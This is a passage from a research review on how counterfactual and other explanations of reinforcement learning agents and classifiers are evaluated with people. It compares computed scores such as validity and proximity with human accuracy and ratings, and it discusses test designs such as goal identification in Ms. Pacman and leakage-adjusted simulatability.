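*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) also uses loan decisions. In one of its experiments, 15 people chose which of several semifactuals they found most useful, so it too measured preference.

### Which effects hold up

The size of an effect depends heavily on what the comparison group saw. The table separates the experiments whose control group had the same examples of play, or the same feedback, from those that compared two kinds of explanation.

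| Explanation | Comparison | People compared | Correct answers | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against no explanation** | | | | |
| Situation the agent needed | Same video and snapshots | 70 | 65% against 27% | Yes |
| COViz with reward decomposition | Scenes only | 54 | 64% against 31% | Yes |
| Experiential explanation | Only what the agent did | 41 | 86% against 55% | Yes, narrowly |
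| COViz alone | Scenes only | 57 | 42% against 31% | No test reported |
| **Against another explanation** | | | | |
| Trajectories from unusual places, recognising behaviour | Random videos | 20 | 36% against 4% | Yes, but near chance |
| Trajectories from unusual places, predicting success | Random videos | 40 | 69% against 63% | No |
| ACTER, preventing a crash | Which action to change | 60 | 17% against 19% | No |
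| SGRL-Advance semifactuals | S-GEN semifactuals | About 60 | 78% against 69% | No |

Counting the Pacman result for GANterfactual-RL, four kinds of explanation have done significantly better than no explanation on a task with right answers. In three of them, people could find much of the answer in the explanation. The experiential explanation named the dangerous object, the reward bars showed the rewards that the questions were about, and the generated images showed the kitchen before anyone tampered with it. An explanation is supposed to contain the information people need, but these results provide little evidence about whether people can answer questions that its designers did not have in mind.

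No experiment has compared showing people consequences with showing them altered states in the same game, so there is no direct evidence of which helps more. The indirect evidence does not favour consequences. COViz alone has no demonstrated benefit over plain scenes, and ACTER's sequences added nothing to a simpler explanation. There was a clear improvement with consequences only when people also saw which rewards were involved. This fits the earlier point that a trajectory mostly shows how the environment works.

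A result on other kinds of AI system suggests another reason why single examples may not be enough. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to see no explanation, the importance of each feature, an ordinary counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values instead of one altered case. Compared with no explanation, only the interval version significantly improved understanding and what the paper calls demonstrated trust. An interval shows roughly where the decision changes, whereas one altered state of Pacman shows only that it changes somewhere between two pictures. This would be fairly easy to test on a policy in a grid world, for example by showing every distance from the ghost at which the agent turns back.

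Other work from 2026 has relied largely on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents with small causal graphs. It asked people whether they agreed that "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". The average rating was 4.00, but a short prediction task would have shown whether people could anticipate the moves. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, measured trust by asking people how much they trusted the system. The settings also remain simple. Gajcin and colleagues note in their bike-sharing paper that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

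The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on understanding. Only the world-model study found a significant improvement in stated trust. Participants did not find ACTER's explanations (p = 0.1115) or RACCER's significantly more trustworthy than simpler ones. Experiential explanations had the highest average on every question except whether they let people judge when to trust the agent. Frost and colleagues came closest to testing that judgement when they asked people to predict where the agent would succeed and fail, but counterfactual trajectories made no significant difference on that task.

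## Whether better scores mean better explanations for people

If methods with better scores reliably helped people understand an agent better, researchers could rank methods by computer and skip most experiments with people. Three of the experiments on policies allow a rough check of whether they do, because each compared two sources of counterfactual states and some scores exist for both.

| Game | Source of the counterfactual states | Validity | Proximity | Plausibility | Correct answers |
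|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Real frames from play | Close to 1 | Not computed, but visibly lower | Real frames | 47%, down from 63% |
| Space Invaders | CSE | 0.17–0.18 | 0.995 | Rated 4.0 out of 6 | 90%, up from 57% |
| Pacman | CSE | 0.20–0.28 | 0.992–0.993 | No score | 39% |
| Pacman | GANterfactual-RL | 0.46–0.59 | 0.995–0.997 | No score | 55% |
| GridWorld | GANterfactual-RL | 0.58 | 0.98 | 76% realistic | 71% |
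| GridWorld | RACCER | 1.0 | 0.99 | 100% realistic | 76% |

People gave more correct answers with the higher-validity method in Pacman and GridWorld, but fewer in Space Invaders. The retrieved frames in Space Invaders were plausible because they came from the game, and the agent had really taken a different action in them, yet fewer people identified the flawed agent after seeing them. CSE's pictures looked less real, and Huber and colleagues later found that the pictures produced the intended action no more often than chance, but they helped people a great deal.

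Both validity figures for Space Invaders warrant some caution. Huber and colleagues measured CSE on a new sample of states, not on the 20 pictures that participants saw. Nobody has measured the validity of the retrieved frames. Olson and colleagues recorded the action the agent took in each frame, including random exploratory moves, so a frame could count as a counterfactual just because the agent moved at random. This probably did not happen often, because a random move in an almost identical frame would have produced a near-perfect match, and many of the matches were poor.

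### Why false pictures could still help

Huber and colleagues suggest that CSE helped because it is good at leaving irrelevant objects alone, even when it fails to change the agent's action. Write C for the set of objects that differ between the query state s and the altered state s′, and R for the set of objects that the policy responds to. Participants could find the flawed agent if

C ⊆ R,

meaning that only relevant objects changed. Validity is the separate condition π(s′) = a′, and neither condition implies the other. CSE's pictures mostly failed the validity check but left the flawed agent's ship alone. The retrieved frames mostly passed it, but the ship often moved along with everything else.

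GANterfactual-RL also leaves the ship unchanged for the flawed agent, and its validity there is 0.53, about three times CSE's. Huber and colleagues conclude that its pictures would be about as good as CSE's for identifying the flawed agent. They did not test this on people, but if they are right, the higher validity would not help people identify that agent.

Validity should matter more when people have to predict what an agent will do. Someone who sees a GridWorld state with the caption "here the agent would chop" may remember it as an example of the agent's behaviour, which would mislead them if the caption is false. In the Pacman task, people only had to name the object at the centre of the agent's strategy, so a false picture in which the right object changed could still help. That would explain why people who saw CSE's mostly false pictures of Pacman did no worse than people who saw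 none.

An implausible picture can be informative in a similar way. Olson and colleagues show an example from the undersea game Seaquest, where CSE generated a picture with two submarines although the game only ever has one. A plausibility check would reject the picture, but someone who knows the game might still infer that the submarine's position mattered to the agent.

### Why three comparisons cannot separate the scores

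People did better with the higher-validity method in two of three comparisons. If validity were unrelated to understanding, they would still do better with that method in at least two of three comparisons half the time. Proximity matched people's performance more consistently, since they did better with the closer pictures in all three games, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

But no experiment varied proximity or validity alone. In Pacman, GANterfactual-RL beat CSE on validity, proximity and sparsity together. In GridWorld, RACCER led on every score except the share of requests it could answer. When several scores improve together, the experiment can't show which of them explains the result, or whether something unmeasured does, such as how blurry the pictures were. Space Invaders is the only case in which different scores favored different methods. There, the two groups' explanations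 also differed in how the researchers chose the alternative action, and retrieved frames were unusually misleading because the agent was blind to its ship.

Whether more plausible counterfactuals make better explanations for people has hardly been tested, because participants in the GridWorld study saw only realistic states. The 76% in the table describes the states GANterfactual-RL generates, not the ones participants saw.

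The same problem applies to validity. Each participant in the Pacman study saw 15 counterfactuals, five for each agent. At the published rates, about eight of GANterfactual-RL's 15 pictures and three of CSE's would have been valid. However, those rates come from separate test sets, while participants saw decisive moments and a restricted choice of alternative actions. The actual numbers could easily have been different, and with only 15 pictures, a difference of two or three could matter.

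Better scores also did not help people choose the right agent for a goal in Pacman or GridWorld. Huber and colleagues had predicted that people would be more satisfied with GANterfactual-RL's pictures than with CSE's, but they did not find this (p = 0.546 after the strategy task).

### Comparing scores with ratings

Researchers have tested the connection more directly for classifiers. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven computed scores with people's ratings of the same counterfactuals. The classifiers predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 of the 85 selected counterfactuals, which gave about 24 sets of ratings per counterfactual.

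Participants saw a table showing the original case beside the altered one, with the changes highlighted. They judged whether the classifier's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The combined quality score was the average of all five answers, including the one about the classifier's prediction rather than the explanation.

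Two of the computed scores were sparsity and proximity. The others measured how close the altered case lies to real cases, how independent the changed features are of each other, whether a second classifier agrees with the new category, and whether the changes cover the features that mattered most to the classifier. The seventh was the trust score, which has nothing to do with anybody's trust. It is the ratio

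trust score = d_other / d_pred,

where d_pred is the altered case's average distance from the nearest real examples of its new category, and d_other is the same distance for the nearest other category. A high value means that the altered case clearly belongs with its new category.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1. With 85 counterfactuals, a true correlation much above 0.3 is unlikely for any of the six.

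The overall figures combine three data sets with different results. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other scores correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and the significant ones were between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, none were significant. Some of the significant correlations may be due to chance. Seven scores, six ratings and three data sets make 126 correlations, so about six would be significant even if no score were related to any rating.

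The direction of these correlations is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so a low number is a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. That is correct only if they reversed the scale first, and they do not say whether they did. The average ratings they report, from 1.83 to 2.29, look unreversed, since understandability has the lowest average and is usually the easiest quality to achieve. If the correlations also use the unreversed scale, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The scores are poor stand-ins for ratings either way, but these results are not a reliable guide to which scores to raise.

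Liedeker and colleagues then asked whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model and tested each model on counterfactuals it had not seen. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does as well as always guessing the average rating. The best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.47 and linear models averaged −1.25, so both did worse than guessing the average.

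The paper's detailed example is predicting people's satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best random forest reached 0.33 using three scores, and using more than three or four made the predictions worse. Even 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts.

These failures are weaker evidence than they appear. Each data set had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, so a model learned from 20 to 24 examples at a time, and a model with seven inputs can easily go wrong with so few. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the scores explained at least 40% of the variation within a data set. To detect a relationship that explained 15%, they would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per data set. For a single score, the same chance of detection required a correlation of at least about 0.5 within a data set. They reasonably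 argue that a score would need a large effect to replace human judgement, but a weaker score could still help discard the worst explanations.

The combined ratings also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale, and one method generated all the counterfactuals. Correlations are usually smaller when the items compared are similar in quality. A developer choosing between a good generator and a bad one would see larger differences.

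The researchers used only the 991 of 2,108 test cases (47%) for which the generator succeeded, so the study provides no evidence about validity, the score on which the methods for policies differ most. The outcomes were also ratings, which in the experiments on policies often did not match how well people understood. A score could therefore predict ratings perfectly and still fail to predict whether people understand the model.

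### Proximity and people's preferences

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) had people choose between two counterfactuals instead of rating them one at a time. Participants imagined that a bank had rejected their loan application and picked the change they would rather make to get it approved. For example, they might choose between earning more and borrowing less.

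In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 people made 20 choices each. They picked the option with the better proximity about 64% of the time and the sparser option about 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that neither score captures people's preferences well enough, though both matched people's choices more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The 64% may not apply to other pairs, because the study used pairs selected so that ordinary and weighted proximity disagreed.

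The weighted version multiplies each change by how hard it is to make:

weighted proximity = Σ_i w_i · |x_i − x′_i| / range_i,

where x_i and x′_i are the old and new values of feature i, and w_i is its weight. A low value is good here. In the pilot, the researchers set the weights themselves, and participants chose the option that these weights favoured only 36% of the time. The participants disagreed with the researchers and with each other. One put improving their credit score second in order of preference, just after borrowing less, while another put it last.

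In the main study, 41 people took part in two interviews of about an hour each. The study derived a set of weights for each person from their choices in 25 loan scenarios. In the second interview, participants chose between an option that was better by their own weights and one that was better by ordinary proximity. They preferred the option based on their own weights 80.2% of the time. They also rejected changes outright beyond certain limits. For example, one participant could not imagine earning over 20% more without changing jobs.

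Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and the limits into a model of how people choose. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). With so few choices, the true rate could be from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also acknowledge that they built and tested the model on data from the same study.

These results are a good argument against treating every feature alike, but the weights measure how hard each feature is to change. That difficulty does not matter to someone watching Pacman, who does not have to move the ghost. Proximity for Atari frames needs weights instead because people notice a missing ghost far more than faint noise.

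People may also find some kinds of change easier to understand than others, regardless of size. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane, with over 330 participants, in which counterfactuals that changed only categorical features were easier to interpret than those that changed both categorical and numerical ones. In Pacman, this would favour counterfactuals that remove a ghost over those that move it a few squares. Proximity and sparsity measure how much of the picture changes, so they cannot capture this difference.

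### What predicts satisfaction

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) uses 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The ratings cover overall satisfaction and seven qualities of each explanation. In one counterfactual, a woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

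The seven qualities together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the change) and trust (the belief that the change would produce the promised outcome). A one-point rise in either was associated with a rise of about 0.36 points in satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. The other five qualities alone explained 58% of the variation.

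Trust in this sense is roughly a person's estimate of validity. Participants could not run the classifier, so their estimates could be completely wrong. A generator could therefore satisfy people by producing changes that they expect to work, whether or not the changes do work.

Domnich and colleagues got their 76% by predicting one rating from seven others that the same person gave to the same explanation. Someone who likes an explanation will probably rate it highly on everything. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), found that nearly all of these ratings correlate with each other and suggests that people grade explanations as a whole. The researchers had also altered some of the explanations to get a wide range of quality, which makes prediction easier. The contrast between the 76% and the failed predictions in Liedeker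 and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that researchers just need better scores.

Domnich and colleagues' conclusion that more complex explanations need not reduce satisfaction is doubtful. It rests partly on a slightly positive coefficient for complexity in their linear model. But participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as ideal, and a linear model cannot represent satisfaction that peaks in the middle of the scale. The paper's charts show such a peak, with the most satisfied ratings near 0 and dissatisfied ones more common at both ends.

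### Closest or plausible counterfactuals

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) measured how people used counterfactuals rather than what they thought of them. Participants played a game called Alien Zoo, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. Nobody told participants the rule, which was that more leaves from plant 2 helped only if the diet also included one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5.

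After every second round, the game showed players a diet that would have worked better. One group saw the better diet closest to the one they had chosen. The other group saw the closest better diet among the model's training examples. Restricting counterfactuals to real examples is a common way to make them plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible diets to help people more.

Instead, players who saw the closest diets had larger packs by the end of the 12 rounds. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = 0.017), and Kuhl and colleagues report a significant gap in each of the last two. The p-values for those two rounds look uncorrected, although they describe all such tests as corrected. With a correction for 12 rounds, only the last gap would remain significant, but it is large, at about 1.1 standard deviations.

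The researchers assigned players to groups at random, so this is better evidence than the Space Invaders comparison. But they excluded 26 of the 100 players for carelessness, 10 from the closest group and 16 from the plausible group. If that removed the weaker players, it probably helped the plausible group more.

Larger packs do not necessarily mean better understanding, since players could copy the suggested diets without working out the rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, the group that saw plausible diets got about 3.2 of the five plants right on average. The other group, which had played better, got about 2.9 (p = 0.255). Guessing would get 2.5 right, and only the plausible-diet group did significantly better than that. So the group that played better showed no better understanding of the rule, and may have understood it slightly less well. The two groups also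 gave the explanations similar ratings, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference in play.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of plausibility and distance. A diet from the training examples is usually further from the player's own choice than the closest diet that works, so the plausible group had to make sense of larger changes. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that small changes might seem more plausible to people, or might motivate them because they had only just missed a better result. In Space Invaders, researchers also guaranteed plausibility by retrieving real frames, which were further from the original, and people did worse there too. These results suggest that realism is not worth a large increase in distance, though a method that achieved both realism and closeness might be better.

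Plausibility may also have had little chance to help in Alien Zoo, because participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat and so could not tell a normal diet from a strange one. Pacman players know the rules, so an impossible maze might distract them or make them doubt the explanation.

### The case for computed scores

Computed scores still have uses. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to prefer them to human judgement when evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning agents. People tend to favour simple and effective explanations, so relying on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. Different testers may also reach different conclusions, and experiments with people take time and money. The benchmark therefore scores fidelity (how well an explanation matches the real reasons for the agent's decision) and stability (whether the explanation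 stays much the same when the input changes slightly). It covers methods that rank the features of a state by importance, not counterfactuals, but the argument applies to both.

The worry about persuasiveness is justified, since all 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said the explanations were useful, including the half whose explanations did not help. A person also cannot tell from a picture of Pacman whether the network would really turn right, while a computer can check this at once. But this is mainly an objection to asking people for their opinions. If people have to predict the agent's next action, a persuasive but false explanation should lower their score. Xiong and colleagues classify these prediction tests as subjective, although the answers are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of the explanation.

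Participant payments for these experiments are fairly low. Liedeker and colleagues paid 167 people £2.75 each, or about £460. Huber and colleagues paid $450 before bonuses, and Kuhl and colleagues paid about $420. These sums leave out website fees and the researchers' time, which probably costs far more. Speed is a greater difficulty than money, because a developer may want to compare hundreds of versions of a generator and nobody can run an experiment for each one.

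A good score can be necessary for an explanation to be faithful without being enough to make it useful. Validity is the clearest example. If a picture is captioned "the agent would go right" and the agent would not, the caption is false, however much people like the picture. Developers can easily check captions, so they have no reason to keep false ones.

Once every picture has passed the validity check, validity can't be used to choose between them. Choosing by proximity or sparsity needs further evidence, because a picture with a large change can still be accurate. These scores are useful only if they predict what people notice and understand. The evidence from classifiers gives little reason to assume they do, and the evidence from policies is too confounded to tell.

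Stability might deserve more attention. If two nearly identical mazes get very different explanations, a person may conclude that the agent is erratic when only the explanation generator is. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Gajcin and Dusparic score explanations for stability.

### What carries over from classifiers to policies

The finding from Liedeker and colleagues that carries over best is that their scores related differently to the ratings in each data set, although the method and questions were the same. Pacman, GridWorld and a bike-sharing scheme differ more than three tables of data do, so there is no obvious reason to expect a score to be more consistent across them. A score that predicted understanding in one game would need to be tested again in another.

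Some scores are harder to use for policies. Closeness to real cases and the trust score both need real examples with known categories. For an agent, the only examples are the states recorded during its own play, categorized by the action it took in each. A cautious agent's record would contain few of the dangerous states that people might want to ask about.

The specific preferences found in these studies carry over least to deep reinforcement learning. Most participants read short tables with named features, and many imagined themselves as the person who had to make the change. Sparsity in a table measures how many visible features change, such as age or income, while in an Atari frame it measures how many colour values change, most of which nobody notices. We therefore can't use a result about how many changed table rows people prefer to decide how many pixels a generator should change.

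Feasibility also needs a different meaning for policies, where the nearest equivalent is reachability. Reachability matters more to someone who intends to act on the explanation than to an onlooker. Domnich and colleagues found that feasibility matters a lot for satisfaction, so their result is mainly a reason to test reachability with people who have to work with an agent.

Kuhl and colleagues' game is the most similar to reinforcement learning, because the players acted repeatedly and saw the results. But the players themselves were learning to act, and the counterfactuals were advice on how to do better. A person who watches an agent has to work out the agent's rule, which may involve a long plan that no single altered state reveals, and none of the studies on classifiers tested that.

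## How to measure understanding and trust

The experiments so far measured understanding by asking people to find a flawed agent, select an object, choose a video or predict a move. Scores on these tasks are not directly comparable, because the tasks require different knowledge and some are easier to get right by guessing. Gyevnar and Towers catalogued tasks with right answers, which helps clarify what each one measures. They illustrate the catalogue with a small grid game in which the agent, a soldier, protects a farmer from skeletons.

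### Tasks with right answers

The simplest task is to look at a state and predict the agent's next action. It tests how well a person knows the policy one state at a time, and it is easy to mark by running the agent. But people can often guess correctly without understanding the policy. Pacman has five actions, but in a corridor the walls leave only two directions, and someone who always answers "straight on" will usually be right. Knowing the game also helps, since most people would expect a soldier next to a skeleton to attack it. Gyevnar and Towers add that a single action explains little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of them. They suggest asking for the next several actions instead, which is also much harder to guess.

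If a test asks what the agent would do in a state shown in the counterfactual explanation, participants can answer by repeating the explanation. It gives the agent's action in the counterfactual state, with a caption such as "here the agent would go right", and also in the original state.

In goal prediction, researchers train several agents with different rewards and ask participants which goal an agent is pursuing over the whole game, as in Huber and colleagues' Pacman experiment. A person can pass this test without being able to predict a single turn. People can also predict moves without identifying goals, as with the dragon-shooting agents, whose moves participants predicted fairly well even though they could hardly tell the two agents apart. Guessing is easier when some of the listed goals look silly, because people assume that agents play sensibly. For example, Gyevnar and Towers list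 dying as soon as possible as a possible goal for the soldier, which most people would rule out at once. Such an option is useful only if one of the agents pursues it. A set of counterfactuals can also give away a goal when the same object changes in every picture and only one listed goal mentions that object.

A sub-goal sits between the next move and the final goal. It is what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Asking about sub-goals would be a good way to test how people interpret the maze with the missing ghost, since that picture fits both an agent that avoids ghosts and one that hunts them. Someone who chose the wrong interpretation would expect Pacman to flee when he is heading for a power pill.

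Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label states by hand and score participants against their own interpretation. They could instead let the agent play on and count the first object it reaches as the correct answer, although an agent sometimes reaches objects by accident. Background knowledge also inflates scores when Pacman is already two squares from a power pill, because participants can guess the sub-goal without understanding the agent. A counterfactual trajectory is more likely to reveal a sub-goal than a counterfactual state is, because it shows where the agent heads next.

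Counterfactual explanations are meant to show what would change an agent's action, so the test closest to their purpose is to have participants identify such a change. Participants can either choose from a set of altered states or edit the state themselves, and researchers can check the answer by running the agent on the altered state. Participants who edit the state can also succeed by guessing, because a large enough change will probably alter the action regardless of what they understand. Researchers would have to limit the size of the edits and measure how often random edits of that size succeed.

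This task carries the greatest risk of giving away the answer, since a counterfactual state is itself a change that alters the action. Gyevnar and Towers say this makes the task hard to use for assessing counterfactual explanations. That is true if people answer questions about the states they saw explained. But a person who has learned from five pictures that the agent turns back when a ghost comes close can try to apply this to a new maze.

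All of these tasks suit someone who is debugging an agent. For people who work alongside one, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring the team's score and how often the partners get in each other's way, for example by attempting the same job. These measures test whether people can act on what they know quickly enough. But the score also depends on how well each partner plays, so a team with a strong agent can score well even if the person understands nothing about it. An explanation shown during play can also work as a hint. For example, a counterfactual might show that the soldier would defend the farmer if the farmer stood three squares closer. The person playing the farmer can then move three squares closer without learning why the soldier responds to the distance.

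Response time is easy to record in any of these tasks, but it is very noisy, and a quick answer may be careless.

### Testing on new states without the explanation

The best-developed remedy for explanations that give away the answer comes from research on classifiers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) points out that three earlier studies asked people to predict a model's output on the same cases the explanations described. Some explanations more or less state the output, so people could read the answer from the explanation.

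In Hase and Bansal's own test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations. They then predicted the model's output for new cases without being able to look back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The explanations covered only the 16 examples, so they didn't give away the answers for the new cases. To do better in the second round, participants had to apply what they learned from the explained examples to the new cases.

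Practice could have contributed to any improvement between the rounds, which Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations alone. Participants saw the examples and the questions a second time, and no group repeated the procedure without explanations. Most of the improvements were small, though, so practice cannot have helped much.

To stop people from succeeding on background knowledge alone, Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of test cases that the model got right and wrong. Otherwise, a person who ignored the model and simply judged whether a film review was positive would agree with a good model most of the time. A test of how well people understand a policy could similarly include as many states where the agent does something surprising as states where it does what a sensible player would do. Without this balance, people could do well on a test about a Pacman agent partly because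 they know Pacman.

Thirty-two undergraduates completed 39 such tests on film reviews and income data. Of five kinds of explanation, only two significantly improved accuracy. Lists of influential features raised it by 11 percentage points on the income data (p = 0.014), and comparisons with typical examples raised it by 10 points in a related test where people predicted the output for an altered input (p = 0.032). One of the other three kinds was a counterfactual method, which showed edits that would change the prediction. With this method, accuracy fell by 2 points on the reviews and rose by 5 on the income data, with margins of error of 13 and 10 points. The test was well designed but far too small to show whether counterfactuals help.

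Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, so withholding the explanations during the test means that a low score may show that an explanation was forgettable rather than unclear. It also doesn't match the situation of a developer who has the explanation on screen while investigating a fault. But it is the right way to test whether people understand the agent, since a person who needs a new picture for every state has not learned the policy.

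If the explanation has to stay visible, researchers can correct for leakage afterwards. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) does this for explanations written in words, using a second model in place of the person who makes the predictions. A case counts as leaking if the second model can predict the output from the explanation alone. The score is

LAS = ½ (Δ_leaking + Δ_non-leaking),

where each Δ is the accuracy with the input and explanation minus the accuracy with the input only, averaged over that group of cases. Weighting the groups equally matters because leaking is so common. By this test, explanations written by humans leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another. As the paper says, this does not make them bad explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), which also uses models as the learners, avoids the problem by withholding explanations at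 test time.

Replacing human participants with a language model would make such tests much cheaper, but recent evidence is discouraging. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds signs that language models often predict a classifier's output from prior knowledge of the task, regardless of the explanation. Hiding the category names is meant to prevent this, but explanations that leaked the category and contained nothing else useful could then score well. The same problem would probably arise with policies, since language models also have extensive prior knowledge of Pacman.

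Studies that test people on new states still need a group that sees no explanation, which Gyevnar and Towers recommend for every study. Only such a group shows what people can work out from the game and the examples alone. The accuracy expected from random guessing, such as one in five, is usually too low a baseline because people rarely guess blindly.

### Identifying goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested goal prediction and also collected ratings in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and blue ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people recruited through Prolific saw a game state with an explanation of an agent's decision and chose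 which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

The four kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual, were a video of the agent continuing to play from a similar moment in its training, a reward forecast (a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps), a sentence stating the agent's next action, and a saliency map. Each participant saw all four kinds in random order and answered four questions about each, which gave 400 answers per kind. Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. Afterwards, they rated how easy each kind of explanation had made it to identify goals and how well they had understood each explanation.

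| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would get 25% right. The third column, calculated from the published counts, covers answers that people gave as "confident" or "very confident".

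Towers and colleagues conclude that only the video beat guessing for all four goals. Overall accuracy with the reward forecast was also clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, but mostly because of one goal. People were right 50.5% of the time for the agent that tried to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. Only that agent had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Because a leaked answer like this can raise the average, researchers should also report results for each goal.

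When the next action was given in words, people did best on the survival goal, at 46.5%. But they chose survival for 144 of their 400 answers and energy pills and ghosts for only 59, so some of this success came from a preference for that answer. Favoring one answer raises the score for that goal and lowers the scores for the others, but it cannot raise the average here because each goal was the correct answer equally often.

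The saliency maps did not help people, but there is only weak evidence that they misled anyone. For all four goals, the most popular answer was wrong, which Towers and colleagues take as a sign that people consistently misread the maps. If people had been guessing, though, this would still have happened about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32).

The study had no group without an explanation. The sentence stating the next action is close to no explanation, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest that such a description can sometimes serve as the baseline. Scores were about 24 percentage points higher with the video than with that sentence. But people who saw the video often confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent was eating dots, more answers named energy pills and ghosts (46) than gave the correct goal (41).

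The video may have succeeded simply because watching an agent play is a good way to learn its goal. Counterfactual images would be worth generating for this purpose only if they worked better than video, and nobody has compared the two on this task.

### What ratings can show

Participants were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers. They got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence was therefore only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship varied by explanation. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones. There was little relationship between confidence and accuracy with the reward forecast or the saliency map.

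For the next action in words, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but their data hardly support this. Confidence was probably unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy was 29%, 29% and 30% at the three middle levels of confidence, which include 343 of the 400 answers. It was 21% at the highest level and 56% at the lowest, but the lowest level had only nine answers.

The ratings people gave after each kind of explanation were no better a guide to their accuracy. People said they understood the written description of the next action about as well as the video (3.50 against 3.56), although they got almost twice as many goals right with the video. The ratings correctly put the video first, but they put the reward forecast last for both ease and understanding, even though it produced the second-best accuracy.

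Earlier, Huber suggested that people who see only one kind of explanation cannot judge what they are missing. That cannot explain the mismatch here, because the same people rated all four kinds. Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch for classifiers. When a participant rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 on a seven-point scale, their chance of a correct prediction changed by somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. The relationship could be zero or slightly positive, but it is too weak for ratings to replace a prediction test.

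The Ms. Pacman study also has weaknesses. Several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, there were no attention checks once the questions began, and four questions per explanation were too few to measure any one person's accuracy precisely. Careless answers would weaken the measured link between ratings and accuracy, so the true link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. But it would have to be much stronger to justify the common practice of treating people's reports that an explanation helped as evidence that it did.

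Ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test, because people who are wrong but confident will probably act on their mistake, whereas people who know they are wrong can ask for help. Researchers need both measures to distinguish these two groups. If a study on policies reports ratings alone, readers can safely conclude only that people liked the explanation or felt that they understood it.

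### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Questionnaires about trust have the same limitation. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on explainable AI, finds that researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it, and that in several studies the answers did not match what people did. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that trust is an attitude, which a questionnaire can measure, while reliance is behaviour that follows the system's advice, which researchers have to observe. A person may distrust a system and rely on it anyway because there is no alternative.

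*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance, or calibrated trust, avoids both, so more reliance isn't necessarily better. How often someone agrees with a system can't measure appropriate reliance, because a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will often be right without having judged any of its advice.

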